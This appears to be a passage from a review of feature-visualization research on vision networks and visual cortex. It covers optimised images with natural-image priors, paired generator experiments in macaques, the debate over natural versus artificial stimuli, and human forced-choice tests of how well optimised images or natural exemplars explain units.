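*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts a synthetic image until the activations in selected layers have the same distribution as those for a set of reference images, instead of maximising an activation. The references are either photographs of a category or the image patches that activate a unit most. To compare two distributions, *VITAL* sorts the activations and pairs them by rank. If a channel's activations are 0, 1 and 5 for a reference and 9, 0 and 2 for the synthetic image, the pairs are (0, 0), (1, 2) and (5, 9), and the mean squared difference is (0 + 1 + 16)/3, or about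 5.7. An image tiled with dozens of dogs' eyes scores badly on this measure, because photographs rarely produce so many high activations in an eye channel. For units in middle layers, *VITAL* also weights activations by their estimated contribution to the unit. Without this weighting, grass might appear in the image for a beak unit because the birds in the photographs stood on grass.

The group used CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, to classify the images. For images made from a ResNet50, CLIP correctly classified 67% of VITAL's images and 13% of MACO's, compared with 69% of real photographs. For one large vision transformer, the figures were 68%, 4% and 65%. Fifty-eight people also rated VITAL's images as closer to the intended category than those from the other methods.

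Some of this success comes from the method itself, because the researchers chose the reference photographs for category units by label. The synthetic image therefore takes on the statistics of that category whether or not the unit depends on them. The ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended category, which shows that the images are effective, but not that the unit depends on everything in them.

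*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a penalty is a hidden prior. Maximising f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the peak of a probability density proportional to exp(f(x)) × exp(−λR(x)). The second factor is the prior, which describes how common each image would be if the unit had no influence. Under a neighbour-difference penalty, the most common images would be blank.

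Choosing the most probable image is also open to objection, because the peak of a high-dimensional distribution can look nothing like its typical members. Suppose each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image independently followed a standard normal distribution. The most probable image would have every value at zero, which is flat grey, but a typical image would have a norm of about √150,528 ≈ 388 and look like static.

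Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a distribution of images, q, instead of a single image. Among all distributions whose average activation reaches a chosen level, they take the one closest to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over images drawn from q. The solution is

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βf(x)),

where β grows with the required activation. For example, suppose 90% of natural images give an activation of 0, 9% give 1 and 1% give 2. If β = ln 10, the formula multiplies these shares by 1, 10 and 100, which gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1. After rescaling, the three kinds make up about 32%, 32% and 36% of q. Ordinary maximisation would return only the rarest kind.

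In practice, a diffusion model stands in for p, and each step nudges the emerging image in the direction that raises the activation. The group tested this on 100 features from a sparse autoencoder variant they had trained on activations from the vision model DINOv3. They tuned their method and MACO to reach similar average activations, 16.2 and 16.5 respectively. Four people who didn't know which method had produced which images rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning. The new method averaged 2.9 and MACO averaged 1.9.

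The clearer images activated the unit about as strongly as the others. But the raters judged clarity, not accuracy, and a diffusion model can produce clear images without any guidance from the unit. Comparing the guided images with ones generated with β set to zero would show what the unit contributed. Zhou and colleagues concede that a natural-image prior may miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model.

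### Two generators for the same neurons

Experimenters working with a living animal can't easily do without an image generator, but they can change which one they use. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once, both guided by responses from the same recording site in a macaque. One search used DeePSim, the generator from the 2019 experiments, which tends to produce textures without coherent objects. The other used BigGAN, which produces near-photographic objects from a code of 256 numbers. Half of the code controls the category of object, and the other half controls details such as its pose.

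Each day they chose one site, usually a small cluster of neurons, and showed images from both searches mixed in random order. Each search used CMA-ES and scored an image by the site's firing rate from 50 to 200 milliseconds after the image appeared. After excluding short or unstable sessions, they had 154 paired searches from two monkeys. A search counted as successful if firing in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

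| Area | Paired searches | DeePSim successes | BigGAN successes | Generations DeePSim needed for 80% of its gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10.1 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 | 14.3 |
| Posterior inferotemporal | 106 | 67 | 65 | 22.1 |

BigGAN's first images evoked stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, which left less room for a significant rise. That can't explain BigGAN's failures in V1, because DeePSim's final images evoked stronger responses there, as they did in V4. Where both searches succeeded, Wang and Ponce expressed the final responses as a fraction of each site's highest average response. In V4 these fractions were 0.90 for DeePSim and 0.78 for BigGAN (24 pairs), while in posterior inferotemporal cortex both were 0.82 (61 pairs). BigGAN reached that level sooner in inferotemporal cortex, in 17.7 generations compared with 22.3 for DeePSim.

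Images that evoked similar firing rates at the same site could look very different. For one inferotemporal site, for example, DeePSim's images showed a brown curved surface, while BigGAN's showed a bird-like creature on grass with a similar curve in its neck. A site like this might respond to two unrelated things, as it would under superposition, or to a local feature that both images contain.

To find which part of the image mattered, Wang and Ponce divided each image into a 13-by-13 grid and measured how well an artificial network's activations at each position predicted the site's firing. The resulting map is an attribution mask. Masks from the two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for masks from different sites. The difference is statistically reliable, but a correlation of 0.13 means that one mask accounts for less than 2% of the variation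 in the other. Some of the match could also come from the site's receptive field, which covers the same part of the image in both searches.

A comparison of the images' content also found a small effect. The similarity of the two final images, measured with another network, averaged 0.414 when they came from the same site and 0.397 when they came from different sites, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Wang and Ponce favour shared local features over superposition. Their data support this on average, but don't establish whether it holds for any single site.

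In inferotemporal cortex, images from DeePSim and BigGAN evoked equal firing rates on average over the whole time window, but that average does not distinguish early responses from late ones. DeePSim's images evoked the stronger response from 50 to 90 milliseconds after they appeared, and BigGAN's did so from 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, DeePSim's images evoked the stronger response until 110 milliseconds, and after that the two were similar.

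Wang and Ponce then tested whether the BigGAN searches had reached a peak. In 55 further experiments, which included two more monkeys, they started from the final code z* and moved away from it in both directions along 10 to 20 axes. For each axis v, they measured f(G(z* + αv)) at a series of steps α. A bell-shaped curve suggests a peak, while a steady ramp suggests that the search stopped before reaching one. After searches that had raised firing strongly, 52% of the 342 axes with a significant effect produced bell-shaped curves and 12% produced ramps. After weaker searches, 25% of 103 axes produced bell-shaped curves and 36% produced ramps. The same kind of neuron can therefore seem to have either form of tuning, depending on where the experimenter starts. Even a bell-shaped curve shows only a peak among BigGAN's images, and a different kind of image might evoke a stronger response.

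Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units in artificial networks. DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer, whether they used evolution or gradient ascent, although the gap narrowed in deeper layers. This was true even for the final units, which score object categories, although BigGAN is the generator that draws convincing objects. Networks' known bias towards texture may be one reason. Another may be DeePSim's flexibility, since it reconstructed random photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN did. But if flexibility alone explained the results, DeePSim should also have outperformed BigGAN throughout the visual cortex, and it didn't. The two generators also differ in architecture and training, so the experiment can't show that the difference between textures and objects caused the results.

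### What an optimised image shows, given its prior

At one site, BigGAN produced an image of a bird-like creature with grass, while DeePSim produced a brown curve that evoked about as much firing. The site therefore does not need a bird, though an experimenter with only the BigGAN result might have called it a bird cell. The curve is more likely to be what drives the site, since it appeared under two priors that otherwise have little in common. The grass may be there only because BigGAN tends to draw whole scenes.

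An optimised image shows only that the unit responds strongly to it and that the search found nothing better among the images its prior allowed. Some visible parts may not contribute to the response. Experimenters can test a part by removing it and measuring the response again, as Tanaka did with the model pear.

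## Natural and artificial stimuli as probes

Physiologists had to choose between realistic and artificial images long before they had image generators. They can test a neuron with scenes like those the animal normally sees, or with bars, gratings (regular stripes) and noise, whose properties they control exactly. Three articles from 2005, all mainly about the early visual system, disagreed about which kind of image is the better probe.

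### The 2005 debate

Bruno Olshausen and David Field reworked an earlier book chapter into the article *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* In *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, a set of slides on the chapter, Olshausen derived the 85% from two rough estimates. He thought physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of V1 neurons, because electrodes miss cells with small spikes and experimenters tend to pass over cells that fire rarely, which he put at 50 to 60% of the population. In the sampled cells, models explained 30 to 40% of the variance in responses. Together these estimates meant that about 14% of V1 was explained (0.4 × 0.35), leaving about 85%. This calculation counts the models as explaining nothing about the unsampled cells, so the 85% is the share physiologists had not yet shown they could explain, and the models may have explained some of it.

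Olshausen blamed part of the shortfall on the stimuli. He asked whether simple and complex cells are real categories or a result of testing neurons with bars. Real-world images come from surfaces that reflect light and partly hide one another. He wanted physiologists to use natural scenes while recording from many neurons at once.

*A natural approach to studying vision* (Felsen and Dan, 2005) calls natural stimuli vital for understanding sensory processing. One reason to expect this is the efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that evolution has fitted visual circuits to the statistics of natural scenes. Natural images and random noise have different statistics, so neurons may respond to them differently (*Complex Cells in the Brain's Vision Center Tune in to Natural Scenes*, 2005).

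Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, took the opposite side in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. They denied that V1 models had failed. Physiologists had already extended the simple linear filter and the energy model with further filters, adaptation, suppression from outside the receptive field, and gain controls, which adjust a neuron's sensitivity to the prevailing brightness and contrast. They had found all of these mechanisms with synthetic stimuli. Rust and Movshon added that nobody had shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the extended model couldn't capture. But they conceded that nobody could yet fit the whole model to an individual cell, so nobody had been able to run the decisive test.

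They recommended building models with controlled stimuli and testing them on natural ones. A complete model's failure on natural scenes would show that some mechanism was missing but not which one, and physiologists would need specially designed stimuli to find it. They made an exception for higher visual areas, where so little was known about the circuits that natural images might be "the best or even the only way to begin". Gross's hand cell is a good example, since it responded to none of the light stimuli his group had planned to use.

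Later experiments gave each side some support. Medical Xpress (2008) reported that a model of the early visual pathway, built by Mante and colleagues from responses to gratings, predicted responses to natural scenes. Köster and Olshausen (2013), in *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, had less success in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. They recorded from all layers of cortex at once and kept all 103 units that fired more than once a second, rather than selecting cells that responded to bars. Their models had to predict whether a unit would fire in each 20-millisecond interval of a natural movie, where a score of 0.5 was chance and 1 was perfect. A flexible nonlinear model predicted better than a linear filter for 94 units, but most scores stayed close to 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, they classed 62% of units in layer 4, the main input layer, as visually responsive,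 but only 8% in layer 6.

These scores don't settle the debate. The cortex's responsiveness rose and fell over a few minutes, which limits the score of any model based only on the image. None of the fitted models included the gain controls that Rust and Movshon thought necessary.

### When features occur together

Rust and Movshon objected to natural stimuli mainly because their features are correlated. Suppose A measures the strength of an edge at one place in an image, and B measures the strength of its continuation nearby. Across natural images, each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Suppose also that a neuron responds only to A, with r = A, where r is its response relative to its average rate.

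An experimenter who doesn't know this might average the images, weighting each one by the response it evoked. The result is

(E[rA], E[rB]) = (E[A²], E[AB]) = (1, 0.8),

where E denotes the average over images. The neuron seems to respond to B almost as strongly as to A. The usual correction is to divide by the covariance matrix C, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere:

C⁻¹(1, 0.8) = (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8)/0.36 = (1, 0).

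The correction works here because the neuron is linear. Suppose it has a threshold. Let A be −2, 0 or 2, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8, and let the neuron fire four spikes when A is 2 and none otherwise. Let B average −1.3, −0.1 and 1.9 at these three values of A, with enough scatter to keep its variance at 1. The correlation between A and B is still 0.8. The weighted average is now (4 × 2/8, 4 × 1.9/8) = (1, 0.95), and dividing by C gives (0.67, 0.42). B's corrected weight is more than 60% of A's, although the neuron's firing still depends only on A.

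If B's average had risen in a straight line with A, from −1.6 through 0 to 1.6, the correction would have worked despite the threshold. Gaussian noise has this property, but natural images are strongly non-Gaussian. An experimenter could instead fit a model with a threshold, but would have to know that the neuron has one. Rust and Movshon argued that separating the neuron's contribution from the correlations in the images requires assumptions about the computation the experiment is meant to reveal. An experimenter using artificial stimuli can avoid this problem by showing A without B.

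Even for a linear neuron, the correction depends on images in which A and B differ, and natural scenes contain few of these. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the direction in which A and B rise together and only 0.2 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. Natural images similarly contain little fine detail, because neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* tried to find the scale at which these cells combine light nonlinearly by smoothing the stimulus before feeding it to a model. With white noise, prediction accuracy depended on the amount of smoothing, which gave an estimate of the scale. With a natural movie, smoothing made no difference or made the predictions worse, because the movie had little fine detail to remove.

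A model can also fit a large natural dataset and still get a basic effect wrong. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, 2019) tuned a standard model of V1 to match people's ratings of how badly distortions had damaged photographs. The tuned model failed to reproduce cross-masking, in which a background pattern makes another pattern harder to see, depending on how similar the two are in stripe width and orientation. The photographs contained no systematic examples of this effect. The group then used simple striped patterns to adjust a modified model, which reproduced the effect and predicted the ratings about as well.

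Natural images are not always a demanding test. In *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008) found that a simple V1-like model, which should have been poor at recognising objects, outperformed the leading systems on a standard set of photographs. Success on uncontrolled photographs is therefore not enough to show that a model has solved the problem that vision solves.

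### When noise and gratings miss the neuron

Artificial stimuli, by contrast, may never activate the neuron. *Narrowing the gap between analytically convenient and naturalistic stimuli* (Victor, 2026) explains why this risk grows further from the eye. An experimenter can predict a linear neuron's response to any image by measuring its response to basic patterns one at a time, such as single spots or gratings, and adding up the results. A nonlinear neuron may respond to a combination of patterns but to none of them alone. Tanaka's pear cell needed both the knob and the body, so testing either alone would not have revealed its preference.

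Random noise can produce any pattern, but there are so many possible patterns that one resembling a neuron's preferred pattern is very unlikely to appear. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 values. The cosine of the angle between a noise patch and the preferred pattern measures how well they match, with 1 for identical patterns. For random noise this averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√1,024, or about 0.03. If the neuron fires only when the match exceeds 0.5, a noise patch has to be 16 standard deviations above the average, which has a probability of less than 1 in 10⁵⁰. A linear neuron, by contrast, would respond slightly to almost every patch, and averaging thousands of patches, weighted by the neuron's responses, would recover its filter.

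Victor notes that noise has worked well in the retina and for the simpler cells of V1, but misses critical aspects of selectivity in V4 and beyond. Testing every possible image is not feasible, since by Olshausen's count even an 8 by 8 patch with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰. For narrowly tuned neurons, natural images are a faster way to find the small part of this space where the neuron responds, but they have the drawback of containing correlations.

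Researchers still disagree about how much the study of V1 needs this shortcut. At a 2016 symposium, Movshon listed what lines, gratings, random dots and controlled textures had revealed and asked, "What more could a reasonable person want?" (Vision Sciences Society, *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*). *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) calls a limited set of simple stimuli inadequate for identifying the key properties of neurons' responses.

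### Victor's case for a smaller gap

Victor thinks the two kinds of stimulus have more in common than this argument suggests. Researchers who use either kind want to describe a neuron over a wide range of inputs that engage its normal mechanisms. Gratings and noise are convenient because their mathematical properties are explicit. The physics of surfaces and light shapes natural images, so they should also have exact mathematical properties, even if nobody has yet worked most of them out.

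He illustrates this with a thought experiment about a weight on a spring. A scientist who knew only polynomials would find the weight's motion awkward to write down. But even before anyone had invented sines and cosines, the scientist could use the equation of motion alone to prove that the motion repeats and has other useful properties.

A scaling argument from physics explains how power in natural scenes varies with spatial frequency. When an observer steps forward, nearby objects pass out of view and distant ones look larger, but the result is another natural scene with the same statistics. Enlarging an image shifts its patterns to lower spatial frequencies, so the statistics can stay the same only if every octave of frequency contains equal power. In a two-dimensional image, the number of waves in an octave grows as the square of the frequency f, so the power of each wave must fall as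 1/f². Photographs show roughly this pattern.

Victor points out that images built to satisfy only the 1/f² rule don't look natural, so the rule is far from a full description. He finds textures more encouraging. Wakita and Motoyoshi reported in 2026 that as few as 16 variables can capture a wide range of natural textures. Computer-generated images fall in between, since they follow rules that are simpler than those of the physical world but often have unknown consequences. Examples include the evolved images of Ponce and colleagues and the synthetic images that Bashivan's group used to stimulate V4 neurons.

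Victor proposes this as a research programme, and his examples support it for spectra and textures but not yet for whole scenes. With better statistics, experimenters could reduce the correlation problem by designing images that keep most natural properties but separate the features they want to compare. They would still need a model of the neuron to interpret its responses.

### Training on one kind of image and predicting the other

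Researchers can use digital twins to test directly whether findings from natural stimuli carry over to artificial ones, and vice versa. At the 2016 symposium, Johannes Burge said that many models that account very well for performance with artificial stimuli generalise poorly to natural ones. In his own work on depth and speed perception, the best rules for processing natural stimuli also predicted how people performed with classic artificial stimuli. If this pattern holds generally, researchers should train models on natural images first.

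Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, tested on a large scale whether a model of mouse visual cortex trained on natural videos could predict responses to artificial stimuli. They trained a shared network on more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos, pooled from eight mice and about 66,000 neurons. They then froze that network and fitted the rest of the model to four new mice, again using natural videos. The artificial test stimuli were drifting Gabor patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots, none of which had been used to train any part of the model.

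With only 16 minutes of natural video from each new mouse, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses to the Gabor patches exceeded 0.55, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of video to do as well. Earlier models trained on natural videos had predicted responses to artificial stimuli poorly, so the amount of data seems to matter a great deal. A large enough collection of natural videos will include many moments when A and B differ, and a flexible network can learn from them. A correlation of 0.55 still leaves about 70% of the predictable variance unexplained.

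*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* found in 2019 that models trained on photographs or on any one of four kinds of synthetic texture predicted V1 responses to all five kinds of image about equally well. This was an easier test than Wang's, because the researchers had generated the textures from the same photographs.

Responses are harder to predict in later visual areas and for images made to drive neurons strongly. Bashivan's V4 model, for example, lost much of its accuracy on its own synthetic images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (Ren and Bashivan, 2024) describes a general gap in prediction accuracy between natural and synthetic images. Synthetic images can also reveal differences between models that natural images do not. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution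 modeling of vision* compared models of human brain activity based on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. On natural images, AlexNet was slightly better in early visual areas and the transformer in later ones, with differences of at most 10 percentage points of explained variance. On synthetic images, the transformer was better in both, by up to 25 points.

Researchers who build digital twins have therefore nearly reversed Rust and Movshon's approach. They often build the model from natural stimuli and use artificial ones as the harder test. But Rust and Movshon also wanted to know the mechanism, and accurate predictions don't reveal it. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) examined several digital twin designs for mouse V1 and found that a model's accuracy doesn't fully characterise its internal representations. Two similarly accurate twins can compute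 their predictions differently.

Olshausen's worry about biased sampling still applies. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) kept only digital twins whose predictions correlated above 0.4 with a neuron's average responses. This retained 84% of the recorded neurons in V1 but 52% in V4. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 and analysed the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeated images. Such selection is sensible for building a model, but the published accuracies then describe only the selected neurons, not the whole area.

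### Natural exemplars and optimised images in networks

Machine-learning researchers face a similar choice between natural examples and optimised images. *Feature Visualization*, by Olah and his co-authors, argues for optimised images because they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause.

Suppose a unit computes f = A, where A and B are features with a joint Gaussian distribution across the dataset. Among images where A is 3, B averages 2.4, so nearly all the strongest exemplars will also contain plenty of B, and someone looking through them can't tell which feature drives the unit. Gradient ascent avoids this problem because changing B has no effect on f. With the norm capped at 1, it ends at A = 1, B = 0.

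An image prior can bring back the confusion between A and B. If the penalty on an image x = (A, B) favours combinations that are common in the dataset, the search maximises A − (λ/2)xᵀC⁻¹x. The solution is C(1, 0)/λ = (1, 0.8)/λ, so B again appears at 80% of the strength of A, as it did in the physiologist's uncorrected average. Olah's group described the methods as a spectrum from unrestricted optimisation to natural exemplars, and noted that the risk of misleading correlations grows as the images become more realistic.

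They also saw advantages in dataset exemplars, which can show what activates a unit weakly or moderately as well as strongly, and which are closer to the inputs a network normally receives. For one channel, the optimised image resembled the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. When the researchers optimised several images at once and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded mostly to fur. They then checked the dataset exemplars, which included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. This follows Rust and Movshon's order of forming a hypothesis from synthetic images and testing it on natural ones. Separate experiments with people are needed to find out whether optimised images or exemplars are more helpful for predicting a unit's activation.

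The analogy with physiology is limited because optimised images differ from the artificial stimuli Rust and Movshon wanted, which vary one known property to test a particular hypothesis. Optimisation changes thousands of pixels at once, and nobody chooses in advance what the image will contain. Optimised images are closer to the stimuli "chosen mostly for their effectiveness" that Rust and Movshon assigned to the exploratory phase, before model-building begins.

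A grating may not activate a narrowly tuned neuron, in which case the experimenter learns little about it. An optimised image almost always activates its unit, but may do so through a pattern that plays no part in how the network normally processes images.

Researchers studying networks also have less need to choose between natural and artificial stimuli than physiologists with limited recording time. They can run a million examples through a network, erase B from the most activating ones, and measure the activation again within seconds.

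"Natural" also has a more definite meaning for a network than for an animal. A network's normal inputs are its training data and the data people give it afterwards, and researchers can sometimes sample from both. Photographs on a laboratory screen only approximate what a monkey sees as it moves around. But exemplars can still mislead if researchers search a dataset unlike the network's usual inputs. In language models, the choice of text can change what a unit seems to respond to.

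## Do optimised images help people predict a unit's response?

Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict its activation for an image they haven't seen. Experimenters can therefore measure whether optimised images or natural exemplars help people understand a unit better by testing their predictions. A research group in Tübingen used this idea in a series of experiments, all with networks that classify photographs.

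### The forced-choice test

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that most later studies adapted. A participant sees reference images for one unit, with strongly activating images on one side of the screen and the least activating ones on the other. Two new photographs, the query images, appear in the middle, and the participant picks the one that activates the unit more. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. The references are either optimised images or natural exemplars, so comparing accuracy shows which kind helps more with this task.

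The test measures whether people can tell which of two photographs activates the unit more, not whether they can say how large either activation is, which part of the photograph causes it, or what the unit contributes to the network's decision.

Borowski and colleagues used GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and treated each channel's average activation as one unit. They made the optimised images with the 2017 method from Olah's group, adding a term that made each unit's images differ from one another. The stronger query photograph was among the 110 most activating of 50,000, and the weaker one was among the 20 least activating.

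In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 channels, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating references for each. They chose correctly in 92% of trials with natural exemplars and 82% with optimised images, and were close to chance with no references. When they were right, they were more confident with natural exemplars than with optimised images, and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average.

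The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and covered 80 channels. With the full set of references, accuracy was 91% for natural exemplars and 72% for optimised images. With only one strongly activating image, it was 73% and 64%. Experts did no better than the others. Participants did about equally well on randomly chosen channels and on channels hand-picked as easy to interpret, so the choice of units probably doesn't explain the result.

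Optimised images therefore gave people information about these units, though less than photographs did. One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the query images came from the same dataset. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so those are the right images to test.

That reply is reasonable for prediction, but a participant can still do well on the test with a mistaken idea of what drives the unit. Take the earlier example of a unit that computes f = A, in a dataset where A and B have a correlation of 0.8. Suppose a participant studies the natural exemplars and wrongly concludes that the unit responds to B. If A is 3 in one query image and −3 in the other, B will average 2.4 in the first and −2.4 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the participant will choose correctly almost every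 time. If A differs by only 1 between the two images, the participant will still be right about 83% of the time.

### Hiding part of a photograph

One way to expose the mistake is to hide A or B and ask what happens to the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues ran such an experiment in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), again with GoogLeNet. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, covering a different part with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more, so chance was again 50%.

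The group tested 18 channels, two from each of nine layers, with 50 crowd workers in each of five conditions. In one condition, the references were natural exemplars with everything blurred except the most important patch. The first two authors also did the whole test to estimate how well people could do at best.

| Reference images | Crowd workers | The two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
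| Natural exemplars | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Blurred exemplars | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for optimised images, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion. Among the crowd workers, only the condition without references differed significantly from the others. References of any kind raised accuracy by six or seven percentage points.

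People could guess fairly well because networks trained to classify objects often respond to the same parts of a picture that people notice. Always choosing the copy with the main object more visible would have scored 63%, as would always choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. Zimmermann and colleagues also measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. People who saw natural exemplars had an average kappa of 0.33 with one another and 0.40 with a rule based on a model of where people look. Much of their performance may therefore have come from general expectations about pictures.

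These results count against the claim that optimised images isolate the cause of an activation better than exemplars do. They also count against a general advantage for natural exemplars, which disappeared among the crowd workers. Correlated features may have helped people in the earlier test, which would explain the disappearance, but the tasks differed in other ways too. A finer test might reveal a difference that this one missed, because a large square can't separate an eye from the face around it, and accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation.

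In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), Wichmann, Brendel and Klein described an experiment meant to find the most that optimised images could tell people about a unit. Participants had to match five sets of natural exemplars. The study concluded that the optimised images do not sufficiently explain hidden units.

### More networks and less extreme photographs

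GoogLeNet is only one network, and the optimisation method had been developed largely on it. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the original forced-choice test to nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included two vision transformers. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, about 76,000 of which passed the quality checks. Around 30 people judged each unit.

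With natural exemplars, people were about 80% accurate for every network, and no more accurate for any of the newer networks than for GoogLeNet. Optimised images were less helpful than natural exemplars for all seven convolutional networks. The group didn't make optimised images for the two transformers because there was no generally accepted method. Optimised images helped more for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary ResNet, but natural exemplars were still far more helpful for both.

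The most important result came from using less extreme query images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained by CLIP's method, the group drew the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of each unit's activations and kept the same extreme reference images. With natural exemplars, accuracy fell sharply at the 99th percentile and further at the lower ones. With optimised images, accuracy was already close to 50% at the 99th percentile. Units that people found easy with extreme photographs were not always easy with less extreme ones.

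An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 photographs do, and even the 85th percentile is well above the median. High scores in the easier test are therefore weak evidence of how well people could predict a unit's response to an ordinary photograph. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the unit might behave differently for the harder images, which would make the test unfair. They found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, and took this as evidence that the behaviour was the same. But several overlapping kinds of response can also add up to a smooth distribution, so the behaviour might still differ.

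The claim that natural exemplars explain units better means only that people who have seen the photographs that activate a channel most and least are better at sorting other strongly and weakly activating photographs from the same dataset than people who have seen images optimised by the 2017 method. This is well established for convolutional image classifiers, since it held across seven networks and in both laboratory and online experiments. It has not been shown for identifying which part of a photograph matters. It also doesn't establish which kind of reference would be better for inputs unlike the dataset, where natural exemplars have no obvious advantage.

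### What a machine can score without understanding the unit

In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a formula. It uses DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are. For each query image q, the computer calculates

d(q) = (average similarity to the strongly activating references) − (average similarity to the weakly activating references).

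Suppose one query image has average similarities of 0.6 and 0.3, and the other has 0.35 and 0.4. Then d is 0.3 for the first and −0.05 for the second, so the first is the better choice. The computer converts the difference between the two d values into a probability of choosing correctly, then averages this probability over 20 trials to get the unit's score.

When based on natural exemplars, these scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. The group estimated that noise in the human data would limit even a perfect measure to about 0.82. They also used the formula to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, and tested 236 people on them. People did better on the high-scoring units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-scoring units.

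The formula only compares how images look and does not represent what the unit computes, yet it predicts human accuracy almost as well as the noise allows. This suggests the forced-choice test largely measures whether a unit's extreme photographs look alike. Visual similarity can be a sign that a unit has one clear meaning, but people can also match similar pictures without working out that meaning. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), by Klindt and others, had already checked another automated index against human data of this kind.

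Zimmermann and colleagues used the formula to score more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.54). Most of the difference between models came from their least interpretable units, since the best units scored about 0.95 in nearly all of them.

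Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) identified a further problem with the test in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates it, but kept the weakly activating ones. Accuracy should have been 50%, but 62 participants scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 46 participants scored 53.6% on a vision transformer. People could still rule out the query image that resembled the weakly activating references.

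Subtracting these baselines reverses the ranking of the two networks. In the 2023 results, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, but the transformer's gain over its baseline was about 26 points, compared with 23 for the ResNet-50. Elimination can't fully explain the advantage of natural exemplars over optimised images, because that advantage remained in Borowski's second experiment even when participants saw only strongly activating references.

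### Human tests of newer optimised images

The studies that found optimised images less helpful all used the 2017 method or adapted it to other networks. Better images might help more, and the papers introducing two newer methods report that their images do.

Fel and colleagues tested MACO, which holds an image's frequency content fixed, in a version of the occlusion experiment. They analysed data from 174 people, who judged units in two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Each person saw reference images from the 2017 method, MACO images with a mask that faded out the less important parts, MACO images without the mask, or no reference images.

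MACO's images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.0 with the mask and 2.5 without it, compared with no references. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without references would be right about 75% of the time with the masked images and 79% with the unmasked ones. MACO's images helped significantly more than those from the 2017 method, whose results did not differ significantly from those with no references. The transformer was harder for people to predict than either convolutional network.

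The experiment differed from the 2021 version in two ways. First, all the units came from the output layer, where each one stands for a named category such as broccoli or cowboy boot. Once participants recognised the category, they could look for it in the photograph, whereas a channel in a middle layer may respond to something with no common name. Second, the placement of the second square changed. In a pilot study with the original placement, the square often covered only background, so people without references were right 83% of the time. Fel and colleagues therefore moved it onto another object or another part of the same object, which means their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier 67%.

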